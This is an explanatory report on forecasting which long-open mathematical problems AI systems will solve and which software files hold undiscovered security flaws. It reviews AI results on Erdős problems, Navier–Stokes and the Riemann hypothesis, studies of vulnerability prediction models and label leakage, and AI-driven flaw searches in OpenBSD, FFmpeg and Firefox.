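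OpenAI announced its ten results on 1 August. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, reports that they came from an internal version of Astra and that each cost less than $2,000 at GPT-5.6 Sol's token prices. A decade without progress on a problem can be observed before anyone solves it, but it is as ambiguous a sign of difficulty as the problem's age.

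### Why people missed the unit distance counterexample

The unit distance problem asks how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points at the corners of a unit square give four such pairs. Squashing the square until one diagonal also has length 1 gives five, the most possible for four points. For large n, Erdős thought that the limit was

n^(1 + C/log log n),

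where C is a positive constant. Since log log n grows without limit, the exponent approaches 1, and the number of pairs would grow only slightly faster than n. OpenAI's model found arrangements with more pairs than that.

Erdős was therefore wrong about the answer, and anyone who trusted his guess would have tried to prove something false. Although the problem looks like elementary geometry, the solution used "unexpected, sophisticated ideas from algebraic number theory", according to the OpenAI announcement quoted in Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026). Few people who work on points in the plane are also experts in that field. The number theorist Arul Shankar said the proof showed that AI models can have "original ingenious ideas".

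A few weeks earlier, GPT-5.4 Pro had solved another Erdős problem, number 1196, with an approach that mathematicians had overlooked. The problem concerns sets of whole numbers related to the primes. According to Physics World, mathematicians had worked on it for 60 years, starting from Erdős's own approach through probability theory. GPT-5.4 Pro's proof took less than a page. Jared Lichtman, a mathematician at Stanford, called it a "Book Proof", an allusion to Erdős's idea that God keeps a book of the most elegant proofs.

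To allow for cases like these, a forecaster could record how many distinct approaches people have tried, which might be more informative than the problem's age. But nobody can know before a problem is solved that the missing tool lies in, for example, algebraic number theory.

### The neglected term in the Navier–Stokes equations

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and researchers have studied them for two centuries. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for showing whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can "blow up", meaning some quantity, such as the speed, becomes infinite in finite time.

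The institute's statement of the problem allows the equations to include a term for an outside force on the fluid. Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* explains that most experts left this term out because they assumed it didn't affect whether a blowup is possible. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa realized that a carefully chosen force might cause one. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, took up this approach with Alpöge about a year before the solution, using Anthropic's models. On 15 August they proved a blowup for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction.

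OpenAI announced the blowup for the full Navier–Stokes equations on 8 September. It had put thousands of agents on the question, according to *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* (Conover, 2026). Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI turned to the outside force only after hearing rumours of his and Alpöge's work. If so, the most useful predictor was that somebody had a promising method, which became known within weeks. The problem's age hardly changed in that time, so it would have given no warning.

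The result initially looked like a possible loophole, because many experts cared about the equations without the force and it was unclear whether the method could be adapted. On 11 September the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) called the problem "apparently" settled and the prize process "deliberately unhurried".

Alpöge and Buckmaster closed the loophole on 20 November by proving a blowup without an outside force. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the proof has a Lean formalization but still needs a professionally written version. The proof uses a computer to build an approximate solution that repeats its own shape at smaller and smaller scales, then shows that an exact solution lies nearby. Experts had expected this strategy to work, but nobody had managed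 to carry it out.

### The Riemann hypothesis, from failure to proof in about three months

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the Riemann zeta function, which takes complex numbers as inputs. The places where it equals zero determine how the prime numbers are spread out. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, these zeros all lie in a vertical strip where the real part of the input is between 0 and 1. The hypothesis is that the zeros in the strip all lie on its middle line, where the real part is 1/2. Mathematicians have worked on the problem extensively, and *The Riemann Hypothesis* (Connes, 2026) surveys 165 years of their approaches.

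In August, Anthropic disclosed a failed attempt at the Riemann hypothesis. An employee had asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at it, and the model tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. A second session coordinated about 60 copies of the model and proved the weaker result that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the critical line. The previous record was 41.6%. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) says the company did not expect these techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis. In *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, Scientific American judged that the hypothesis was no closer to being solved than a week earlier.

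In October OpenAI released a proof that no zeros have a real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues explain that mathematicians had previously excluded only a narrowing sliver at the edge of the strip.

Alpöge found a proof of the full hypothesis with Claude and released it on 20 November. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people have ever written in that language. Independent mathematicians checked it the next day with several proof checkers. There is no readable version yet. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt to produce one ran to more than 250,000 pages.

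Williams reports that mathematicians are still examining another possible proof, a 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI and had shared with colleagues months earlier. If it is correct, humans became able to prove the hypothesis at almost the same time as AI, after more than 160 years.

The August failure was a very poor guide to the next attempt. Failures by AI go out of date quickly, because the next model may be much better or its user may choose a better approach. A problem's reputation may also contribute to the failure. Anthropic thinks that Claude doubted it could make progress partly because its training had taught it that open problems are hard, and that encouragement seemed to help. Anthropic used a similar prompt for the Jacobian conjecture, and Barreto and Price similarly presented Erdős problems to GPT-5.2 as easier than they were. Neither Anthropic nor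 Barreto and Price describe a controlled comparison.

### Successes without a success rate

Age and fame did not prevent AI from solving these problems. But the list contains only successes, so we can't use it to calculate how often AI succeeds on old or famous problems. Tao's complaint about unreported failures applies here too.

Willison pointed out that OpenAI did not say how many attempts had failed when it reported the ten August results. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, passed on a rumour from a mathematician's blog that the company had tried about 500 problems, which would mean a success rate of 2%. If every attempt had cost $2,000, the whole search would have cost a million dollars, or $100,000 per solution. These figures rest on hearsay, and OpenAI may have spent much less on the failures.

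OpenAI disclosed how many problems its model attempted for the October release, which allows a rough check of whether famous problems were harder for it. Leech and colleagues count apparent proofs for 90 of the top 500 problems in one AI-generated ranking of importance in mathematics. The model may not have tried all 500, so its success rate on the ones it tried was at least 18%, compared with 9% overall.

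This doesn't mean that famous problems are easier. OpenAI may have used more computing on them, and Leech and colleagues infer that the zeta function result took far more than average. One proof might also cover several entries in the ranking. But the figures give no evidence that the model did worse on famous problems.

The old curves also hardly apply to AI. At 1% a year, mathematicians would settle about 5 of 500 famous problems annually, but OpenAI released apparent solutions to 90 in one day. Even if a third of those were incomplete, the rate would be far above any in the historical data.

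Isolating the effect of age would require knowing when each of the roughly 4,000 attempted problems was posed, including the ones the model failed to solve. Adamczewski's OEIS charts make this kind of comparison, but mostly for obscure conjectures. The success rate also depends heavily on which problems are on the list and how much effort is spent on each one. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45%, five times as high.

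### Public forecasts and how they fared

In an interview with Epoch AI in early 2026, the mathematician Daniel Litt said AI could handle contest problems at about the level that a strong student could solve in a couple of hours. He expected that within a year it would settle "mildly interesting" conjectures, meaning ones that someone had stated in print and, ideally, thought about for at least a few hours. His prediction came true but was far too modest, since AI disproved the unit distance conjecture within months.

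Traders on the prediction market Manifold also expected slower progress than occurred. In December 2025, traders in *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?* gave a 13% chance that AI would solve one of the open conjectures on Wikipedia's list before 2027. By April the figure had risen to 29%. The Jacobian conjecture, which is on the list, was resolved in July. Traders did better in an earlier market with a later deadline, *Will an AI solve any important mathematical conjecture before January 1st, 2030?* In July 2025 they put the chance at 71%, using a list of problems that included the Riemann hypothesis.

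Forecasters were much too cautious about the Riemann hypothesis. According to Williams, Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, and prediction markets gave low odds. Superforecasters, who have a strong record of accurate predictions, gave a 10% chance that another of the Clay Institute's seven prize problems would be solved by the end of 2026.

Some experts based their expectations on the kind of solution a problem would need. In July the mathematician Kevin Buzzard told Roytburg that AI could not yet produce a delicate 150-page proof, because language models tend to fill gaps with plausible-sounding text. He may well have been right about the models available in July, but OpenAI's October proof about the zeta function was 199 pages long and came with a Lean formalization.

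One surprise doesn't prove that a forecaster was badly calibrated. Several surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence, but these forecasts all depended on how fast AI would improve, so one misjudgement could have made them all wrong. Writers are also more likely to quote a forecast that failed dramatically than one that was roughly right. The forecasts for P versus NP erred in the opposite direction, overestimating the chance of a solution by 2024, when the problem was still unsolved.

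## Vulnerability prediction: code complexity, change and defect history

Software researchers have long worked on a similar problem, predicting which files in a program contain security flaws that nobody has reported yet. They have more data than people who forecast mathematics, because a large program has thousands of files and its developers keep a dated record of every change and repair. Since the 2000s, researchers have used these records to build *vulnerability prediction models*, which estimate statistically which parts of a program are likely to contain security flaws. Some early models seemed accurate enough to be useful, but results were much worse in later tests where the models could use only what developers knew at the time.

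### Measures of code and its history

The usual measures are all ex-ante features. The simplest is the number of lines of code. Cyclomatic complexity, the count of independent paths, is usually the number of yes-or-no decisions plus one. For example, this fragment sets the price of a ticket:

```
price = 10
if age < 12: price = 5
if member: price = price - 1
```

The code contains two decisions, so its cyclomatic complexity is 3. There are four routes through it, since a customer can be a child, a member, both or neither. Only three count as independent, because the route for a child who is also a member just combines steps from the others. A thousand lines of code with no decisions would have a complexity of 1.

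Researchers usually count code churn in lines. If programmers rewrite the same ten lines thirty times, the churn is 300 lines, even though the file's length hasn't changed. *Developer activity* covers who made the changes, including how many people worked on a file and whether they also worked together elsewhere. Models can also use a file's defect history, and some use its *imports*, the other files whose code it relies on.

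To train a model, researchers label each file as vulnerable or clean and use a statistical method to find combinations of measures that separate the two groups. "Vulnerable" almost always means developers have repaired a security flaw in the file, and "clean" means they have not.

### Mozilla: imports and earlier fixes

Neuhaus, Zimmermann and colleagues (2007), in *Predicting Vulnerable Software Components*, studied the code of Mozilla, a web browser and email program, as of 4 January 2007. They combined each source file with the header file of the same name, which gave 10,452 components. Developers had fixed vulnerabilities in 424 of them, or 4%.

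The team found no correlation between complexity and the number of vulnerabilities, but imports were informative. For example, 13 of the 14 components that imported the file nsNodeUtils.h had needed security fixes. Importing a file doesn't cause a flaw. The team's explanation is that imports show what a component does, and some jobs are riskier than others. The four components with the most security advisories all dealt with scripts, the small programs that web pages run inside the browser.

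The team trained a model on a random two thirds of the components, tested it on the rest, and repeated this 40 times. With imports, the model found 45% of the vulnerable components on average. With function calls, 70% of the components it flagged were vulnerable, compared with 4% for random selection.

Neuhaus and colleagues also disputed the common belief that components with past vulnerabilities will probably have more. They pointed out that 292 components had appeared in only one advisory and 132 in two or more. They then checked which components developers had fixed in response to new advisories by 24 July 2007. The percentages in this table follow from their counts, assuming the number of components stayed about the same.

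| Components on 4 January 2007 | Number | Fixed by 24 July | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an earlier security fix | 424 | 81 | 19% |
| Without one | 10,028 | 68 | 0.7% |

These figures support the common belief better than the paper suggests, because a component with an earlier fix was about 28 times as likely to need a new one. But four out of five such components needed no further fix in that period, and a reviewer who looked only at components with earlier fixes would have missed 46% of the components that developers fixed.

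The random splits tested whether known flaws in some components could predict known flaws in others. The team also made a real forecast by publishing the ten components its model ranked highest. Five of them later needed security fixes, according to the project's page at Saarland University.

### Windows Vista: many weak signals

*Searching for a Needle in a Haystack* (Zimmermann, Nagappan and Williams, 2010) tested a wider range of measures on Windows Vista. The study counted a *binary* (a compiled program or library) as vulnerable if Microsoft changed it in a security update after release. Vista had over 40 million lines of code, but the US National Vulnerability Database listed only 66 vulnerabilities for it by April 2009, so few binaries were affected.

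They computed the rank correlation between each measure and the number of vulnerabilities per binary. The correlation is 1 if the two rankings agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Measure of a binary | Correlation with vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| Number of edits | 0.29 |
| Lines of code | 0.28 |
| Total cyclomatic complexity | 0.28 |
| Engineers who had worked on it and left Microsoft | 0.27 |
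| Engineers who had worked on it and stayed | 0.26 |
| Code churn | 0.25 |
| Blocks of code that tests had run | 0.16 |

All of these correlations are small, and the measures overlap because a large binary tends to have more decisions, edits and engineers. A large binary also has more blocks to test, which may explain the odd result in the last row, where more testing goes with slightly more vulnerabilities. *Retrospective* (2025), which looks back at a 2007 paper on predicting ordinary defects, quotes an older finding that measures of code structure are often "no more than a proxy for" the number of lines. The 2007 paper found that such measures could still predict defects much better than the methods of the time.

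Higher counts of engineers went with more flaws. Zimmermann and colleagues cite an earlier study of the Red Hat Linux kernel in which files changed by nine or more developers were 16 times as likely to have a vulnerability as other files. But these counts may be a poor measure of how carefully anyone searched a file for flaws, because people who change a file are usually adding features or repairing something.

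When the team used the measures to predict which binaries were vulnerable, the best models reached a median precision of 67%, but a model that combined all the measures found only about one in five of the vulnerable binaries. A model based on which other binaries each one depends on found more of them, with a median recall of 40% and a median precision of 60%. As with Mozilla's imports, the reason may be that binaries that connect to the internet share certain dependencies and are more exposed to attack.

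### Firefox and the Linux kernel: high recall, low precision

Shin, Meneely and two colleagues (2009) ran a test closer to real use, on the Firefox browser and Red Hat's version of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. For Firefox, they combined 34 releases into 11 consecutive groups, trained models on three groups and tested them on the next. They had only one release of the kernel, so they used random splits. The table shows their average results for the kernel and for the first group of Firefox releases they tested. The last two columns compare the inspection work with the work needed to find the same share of flaws by choosing files at random.

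| Project | Measures used | Recall | Precision | Saving in files | Saving in lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox | Complexity | 79% | 3% | 68% | 6% |
| Firefox | Code churn | 84% | 3% | 72% | 33% |
| Firefox | Developer activity | 85% | 3% | 69% | 34% |
| Kernel | Complexity | 90% | 3% | 51% | 7% |
| Kernel | Code churn | 82% | 5% | 70% | 32% |
| Kernel | Developer activity | 81% | 5% | 70% | 31% |

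The complexity models left reviewers with far fewer files to inspect but almost as many lines, because they mostly flagged long files. In Firefox, the 26% of files that the complexity model flagged contained 79% of the code. Shin and Meneely concluded that complexity was a weak indicator and that a file's history was more useful. For Firefox, the number of changes to a file was enough by itself to meet the study's targets (at least 70% recall, with false alarms on less than 25% of clean files) in every test. Models with several measures were not noticeably better.

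At a precision of 3%, a reviewer reads over 30 files for each vulnerable one. Only 0.9% of the files in that group of releases were vulnerable, so a reviewer choosing at random would read about 110. Even so, Shin and Meneely estimate that one engineer inspecting a file a day would need over seven years to get through the 2,640 files their combined model would flag.

Precision is only 3% here, compared with 70% for Neuhaus's model, even though Firefox shares much of its code with Mozilla. The lower base rate here explains part of the gap. Shin and Meneely also trained their models on equal numbers of vulnerable and clean files, which makes a model flag many more files than it otherwise would. It then finds more of the vulnerable files but raises far more false alarms.

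Testing on successive releases also revealed a drop in performance that random splits hide. The number of vulnerable Firefox files fell to 14 in one group of releases and rose to 84 in the next. The models suddenly performed worse on that second group, perhaps because they had trained partly on releases with few vulnerable files. A model can therefore become less accurate over time even if the same measures still help predict vulnerabilities.

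### Why Microsoft's teams did not use these models

By 2015, Microsoft's product teams were using models to predict ordinary defects, but not vulnerabilities. *Challenges with Applying Vulnerability Prediction Models* (Herzig and Murphy, 2015) investigated why by rebuilding a vulnerability model for two releases of Windows. For binaries, the model had a precision of about 75% and a recall of about 20%, similar to the Vista results.

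However, even when a model correctly flags a binary, an engineer still has to find the flaw, and a binary often has more than a million lines of code, which is too much to inspect. The engineers preferred predictions for individual source files, but at that level precision fell below 50% and recall below 20%.

A precision figure therefore means little without the size of the unit. A model that treated all of Windows as one unit and predicted at least one vulnerability in it would always be right, but the prediction would be useless because it wouldn't narrow down where to look.

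### Training on flaws that nobody had found yet

A more serious problem is that many of the studies labeled their training code using fixes made after the predictions would have been needed. Suppose that in August 2007 a researcher wants to know whether a model could have helped Mozilla's developers in January. She labels the January code using every security fix up to August, trains a model on it, and tests the model on the next release.

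Her training data now labels 68 extra components as vulnerable because developers first fixed security flaws in them between January and July. A model that Mozilla's developers trained in January would have learned that these components were clean, since nobody could have known then to label them as vulnerable. Most files change little between releases, so the same components are likely to appear in the test release with the same imports and about the same length. Her model can therefore classify them correctly by matching them to its training data.

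Sellitto, Sheykina and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study on the Performance of Vulnerability Prediction Models*, distinguish three ways to test a model:

1. *Cross-validation* splits the files at random. A model may train on data from later releases and then "predict" flaws in earlier ones.
2. *Release-based validation* trains on earlier releases and tests on a later one, but the labels still include flaws that people discovered afterwards.
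3. *Real-world labelling* also keeps the releases in order, but labels a file as vulnerable only if somebody had already discovered the flaw by the date of training.

The third method requires a date for each vulnerability. *Learning from what we know* (2022), for example, uses the date of the fix to decide whether a vulnerability may appear in the training data.

Jimenez, Rwemalika and colleagues (2019), in *The Importance of Accounting for Real-World Labelling When Predicting Software Vulnerabilities*, measured how much this matters. They tested models on the Linux kernel, on OpenSSL, which encrypts internet connections, and on Wireshark, which analyses network traffic. They scored the models with the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC), which takes account of all four possible outcomes:

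MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP is the number of vulnerable files the model flags, and FN is the number it misses. FP is the number of clean files it flags, and TN is the number it does not flag. A perfect model scores 1, guessing scores about 0, and a model that is always wrong scores −1.

The hypothetical predictor from the start of the report, which flagged 250 of 1,000 files and caught 16 of the 20 vulnerable ones, has an MCC of 0.18. If it had caught the same 16 with only 21 flags, it would score 0.78. If it had flagged 250 files and caught only 10 of the 20, it would score 0.08. Flagging 250 files at random would catch 5 on average.

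The results for the three programs cover almost the same range:

| Program | Mean MCC with later discoveries in the labels | Mean MCC with only what people knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| OpenSSL | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| Wireshark | 0.43 | 0.10 |

The kernel's result went from the best to the worst. A developer who read the first column would have expected a reliable tool but got one only slightly better than chance.

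The scores may have fallen because the high ones came partly from models recognizing files whose labels they had already seen in training. The low scores may also reflect poor training, because realistic labels include fewer known flaws and mark files with undiscovered flaws as clean. Jimenez and colleagues therefore did not show that imports or churn are unrelated to vulnerabilities, since a model may be unable to learn a real connection from the labels available at the time.

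A model with a low MCC can also have some practical value. Shin and Meneely's combined model for Firefox found 85% of the vulnerable files and reduced the number of files to inspect by 72%, but applying the formula to it gives an MCC of only about 0.13. The MCC is low because vulnerable files are so rare and the model raises many false alarms.

Sellitto and colleagues repeated the comparison on phpMyAdmin and Moodle, two web applications written in PHP. Their data covered 126 vulnerabilities, and their model used twelve measures of the source code. Performance again dropped considerably outside the idealized test.

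### Rare flaws among a million changes

Later work has found that published scores are also too high because researchers often leave out most of the harmless code, which makes flaws seem far more common than they are. *Toward Realistic Evaluations of Just-In-Time Vulnerability Prediction* (Nguyen, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) examined models that check each *commit*, a recorded set of changes, for flaws when a programmer submits it, since a warning at that point could keep a flaw from reaching users.

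Earlier tests used only commits that introduced or fixed a vulnerability, but most commits do neither. Nguyen and colleagues collected over a million commits from the Linux kernel and FFmpeg, a program that processes video and sound, and tested eight methods with and without the ordinary commits.

They measured success by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly a model's average precision as it flags more commits. Random guessing scores about the same as the proportion of commits that are vulnerable, so the guessing scores below are based on that proportion.

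| | Linux kernel | FFmpeg |
|---|---|---|
| **Only commits that introduce or fix flaws** | | |
| Safe commits for each vulnerable one | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Approximate score from guessing | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Average score of the eight methods | 0.805 | Over 0.8 |
| **All commits** | | |
| Safe commits for each vulnerable one | 217 | 17 |
| Approximate score from guessing | 0.005 | 0.06 |
| Average score of the eight methods | 0.016 | 0.091 |

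The average score on the kernel fell by 98%, but the score from guessing fell by 99%, so the drop exaggerates how much worse the methods became. On average, the methods still did about three times as well as guessing on the kernel, and somewhat better than guessing on FFmpeg. Nearly all their warnings would still be false alarms, which makes them far too weak for a useful warning system. One method, JIT-Fine, scored 0.96 on FFmpeg in the easy test. With all commits included, it scored 0.111 on FFmpeg and 0.005 on the kernel, which is about what guessing would achieve.

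Nguyen and colleagues tried five standard ways to handle the rarity of vulnerable commits, such as training the model on extra copies of them or leaving out some of the safe commits. None helped, and some made the results worse.

The same problem affects models that learn directly from the text or structure of code instead of from measures like churn. Models of this kind had scored up to 99% in earlier evaluations, but the four that Chakraborty, Arumugam and colleagues (2024) tested in *Revisiting the Performance of Deep Learning Based Vulnerability Detection* performed much worse on entire codebases. Al Debeyan (2024) notes that vulnerable code can make up as little as 0.1% of a project. At that base rate, the hypothetical predictor would have a precision of only 0.3% with the same recall and false alarm rate.

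Some test sets also contain copies of the training examples, so a model that has memorized an example can appear to have detected a vulnerability. Ray and Chen found many duplicates in older datasets. With colleagues, they introduced PrimeVul, a new dataset for testing language models on detecting vulnerabilities.

### Reported flaws are a biased record

Real-world labelling prevents models from using future discoveries, but it doesn't make the labels accurate. *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (2023) found that roughly 20–71% of the "vulnerable" labels in real-world datasets were wrong. Nguyen and colleagues found that an existing dataset counted an FFmpeg commit as a security fix, although it only changed a text file in the documentation.

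The "clean" labels are harder to check because they depend on nobody having reported a flaw. In Mozilla, all but one of the components that used a particular set of imports had needed a security fix. Neuhaus and colleagues could not tell whether the exception was safe or had an undiscovered flaw. Flagging it would have counted as a false alarm in their test, but the prediction would prove correct if someone later found a flaw there.

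In *Detecting the 1%*, a talk about vulnerability research, Laurie Williams (2020) distinguishes latent, detected, exploitable and attack-prone vulnerabilities. Most prediction models learn from detected vulnerabilities, but people want to use the models to find latent ones. This works only if the two kinds occur in similar places.

The chance that a flaw is reported depends on how likely people are to look at the file and notice it. Suppose 100 files each contain one flaw. Reviewers study 50 of them closely and find half of the flaws, but barely look at the other 50 and find only 4%. They will report 25 flaws in the first group and 2 in the second, although both groups have the same number of flaws. A model trained on those reports will learn to recognize whatever the first group has in common, such as being popular, recently edited or easy to test.

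The link between past and future fixes in Mozilla has another possible explanation. The code in those 424 components may have been worse, but reviewers also learn from a report where to look, and someone who has just repaired a flaw may notice another nearby. In *Improving Vulnerability Discovery Models*, Ozment criticizes research that treats discoveries as independent of one another. If one discovery leads to the next, a file's defect history partly measures how much attention the file has received.

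Churn and developer activity are ambiguous in the same way. Every edit can introduce a mistake, but it also requires someone to read the code, and they may notice an older mistake.

Shin and Meneely acknowledge that their analysis leaves out undiscovered vulnerabilities, but they think the wide use of Firefox and Linux limits the problem. That argument is more convincing for code that millions of people run every day than for a rarely used part of the kernel. A direct test would pick files at random, have reviewers spend the same time on each, and compare the flaws they find with the model's predictions. The studies described here instead relied on the vulnerabilities people happened to report.

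### Where a flaw is and how hard it is to find

Even knowing exactly which files are vulnerable would not show how hard each flaw is to find. These studies recorded where developers had fixed flaws, but not how long anyone had searched or how often a search had failed. A file would be labeled "vulnerable" whether a reviewer noticed an obvious mistake in ten minutes or a specialist found an obscure one after months of work.

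The National Vulnerability Database rates each vulnerability's "access complexity", which is how difficult an attack would be. Of the 66 Vista vulnerabilities, 32 were rated low, 31 medium and 3 high. These ratings don't measure how hard the flaws were to find. Someone can assign a rating only after the flaw is known, and a flaw that is easy to exploit may still have been very hard to notice.

Predicted locations could reduce the amount of code an AI system has to read, but the reduction may be small. The files that Shin and Meneely's combined model flagged in Firefox still contained 61% of the code. If a system can read all the code, its success may depend more on whether it recognizes the flaw when it reaches the right lines, and none of the measures in these studies was designed to predict that.

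The training data also includes only flaws that people have found, so it omits any they overlooked or never looked for. The model may therefore be least reliable for the flaws that people are worst at finding, some of which may be easy for an AI system to find.

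## Old and heavily tested software: what AI has still found there

In 2026, AI models searched for flaws in several programs that people had used, reviewed and tested for decades. The results bear on two features of software that are known before a search begins, the age of the code and how much testing it has already had. We would expect old, heavily tested code to have few flaws left, and earlier studies partly support this.

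### Do flaws run out as code ages?

OpenBSD is an operating system whose developers have long made security a priority. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter collected 140 vulnerabilities reported in it between 1998 and 2005 and searched old source code to find when each had entered. Of the fifteen versions they studied, the first already contained 87 of the flaws. Reports of these original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a drop too large to be explained by chance. But half of the original flaws took at least 2.6 years to be reported, and the researchers estimated with a statistical model that about a third were still undiscovered at the end of the period.

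At least 61% of the lines in the last version had not changed since the first, so it isn't surprising that most of the reported flaws were old too. Reports could also have fallen because people searched less. Nobody recorded how many people had looked for flaws or for how long, so Ozment and Schechter could not correct for this.

Other studies disagree about the decline. In an earlier paper, *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla could not rule out that people keep finding flaws in a program at a constant rate for many years. Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox data in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?* They concluded that both programs became less vulnerable with time.

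In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (2022), Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues studied 11 open-source projects, including Firefox, FFmpeg and the Linux kernel. They estimated how long each of more than 5,000 vulnerabilities stayed in the code before it was fixed, mostly by checking when the lines around each fix were written. A single estimate can easily be wrong by two or three years, but the errors largely cancel out in an average.

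The average lifetime was about 4.1 years. It ranged from 2.1 years for Chromium, the browser on which Google Chrome is based, to 8.7 years for tcpdump, a tool that records network traffic. The lifetimes roughly follow an exponential curve, like the waiting times for famous conjectures. The share of flaws that survive for t years is then

S(t) = e^(−t/4.1).

On this curve, 2% of flaws last 16 years and 0.1% last 27 years. However, the curve stops fitting well after about 14 years, and it describes only flaws that somebody eventually found.

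Google (2024) used lifetimes like these to estimate that five-year-old code has between 3.4 and 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. The ratio is e^(5/L), where L is a vulnerability's average lifetime in years. It is 3.4 for the 4.1-year lifetime that Alexopoulos and colleagues found, and 7.4 for a 2.5-year lifetime, which is closer to Google's own experience. Both figures are calculated from lifetimes rather than from counts of flaws in old and new code, so they also leave out flaws that nobody has found.

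Google's experience with Android, its phone operating system, supports the general idea. Around 2019, Android's programmers began writing more of their new code in languages that prevent memory errors, such as writing past the end of the space set aside for some data. Most of the existing code stayed in the older languages and aged. Memory errors still became less common, and their share of Android's vulnerabilities fell from 76% in 2019 to 24% in 2024. Aging probably doesn't explain the whole drop, since Google was also working to make the code in the older languages safer.

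Old code can contain most of a program's flaws even if it has fewer flaws per line. Suppose a program has 900,000 lines of five-year-old code, with 10 flaws per 100,000 lines, and 100,000 lines of new code, with 34 flaws. The new code has 3.4 times as many flaws per line, but the old code contains 90 of the 124 flaws.

### Testing that ran the faulty line and missed the fault

The main automated test for such programs is *fuzzing*, which feeds a program huge numbers of random inputs and checks for crashes. Open-source developers began using modern fuzzers widely around 2016. Alexopoulos and colleagues expected the tools to find many old memory errors at first, which would raise their average lifetime, and then to catch new errors quickly, which would lower it. They saw neither effect in the Linux kernel, where the lifetimes of memory errors followed the same trend as those of other flaws.

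One possible reason is that fuzzing is never finished. In one small part of the kernel, a tester reported batches of flaws in 2017 and 2019, and other researchers then found more with a new kind of fuzzer. Alexopoulos and colleagues concluded that calling code "already fuzzed" may be misleading. Their data also left out most of the bugs fuzzers find, because developers often fix them without recording them as vulnerabilities, so fuzzing may have helped in ways the data could not show.

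Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model Anthropic announced in April 2026, found a 16-year-old vulnerability in FFmpeg, one of the most thoroughly tested programs in the world. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem. How often tests have run a line is therefore a poor measure of how well anyone has checked it.

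The age of this flaw is also debatable. A programmer made the underlying mistake in 2003, but it was harmless until someone reorganized the code in 2010. In any case, a flaw's age can be known only after the flaw is found, so a forecaster can use only the age of the code.

Mythos Preview's oldest find was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. It entered the code in 1998, the first year of Ozment and Schechter's data, and nobody reported it during the years they studied. Carlini and colleagues ran the model on OpenBSD about 1,000 times for under $20,000 in total. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but they point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

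### What the searches covered and what they found

Anthropic chose which examples to describe, and a 27-year-old flaw attracts more attention than a two-year-old one. So we can't tell from the ages of a few finds whether AI does better in old or new code. Figures for whole searches are more useful, especially where somebody reported how much the model searched. Dashes mark missing figures.

| Software | Model | Amount searched | Found | Cost |
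|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD | Mythos Preview | About 1,000 runs | The 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings | Under $20,000 |
| FFmpeg | Mythos Preview | Several hundred runs | The 16-year-old flaw and several others | About $10,000 |
| Firefox | Claude Opus 4.6 | Nearly 6,000 files | 112 reports, including 22 vulnerabilities | – |
| Firefox | Early Mythos Preview | – | 271 vulnerabilities | – |
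| About 1,000 open-source projects | Mythos Preview | About 7,000 entry points | At least 605 crashes | – |
| curl | Mythos Preview | 178,000 lines | 1 vulnerability and about 20 other bugs | – |

The first Firefox search comes closest to showing how much code a model read without finding anything. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks, 14 of which Firefox's developer, Mozilla, rated high-severity. Anthropic states that the search covered nearly 6,000 files and led to 112 reports. If each report concerned a single file, about 98% or more of the files led to no report.

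The 1,000 projects in the search came from OSS-Fuzz, a program that continuously fuzzes important open-source code, so all of them had already been through heavy automated testing. The model had one run at each entry point, a place from which to start testing the code. More than 90% of these runs produced no crash. Most of the crashes were in the two lowest of five severity levels, where a crash is not necessarily a vulnerability.

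Opus 4.6 produced about 250 to 275 crashes from the same entry points, less than half as many as Mythos Preview. Both models were tested on the same projects, so the projects' age and testing history can't explain the difference. Luck is an unlikely explanation with thousands of runs, so the difference probably comes from the models.

Two Firefox versions after the fixes for the 22 vulnerabilities, Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* announced fixes for 271 more, which an early version of Mythos Preview had found. Some were up to 20 years old, according to The Decoder, which also reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security problems in April, compared with a previous record of 76 in March. The second search may have been more thorough as well as using a better model, but many vulnerabilities had clearly remained after the first search and after the nine years of improvement that Shi and colleagues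 measured.

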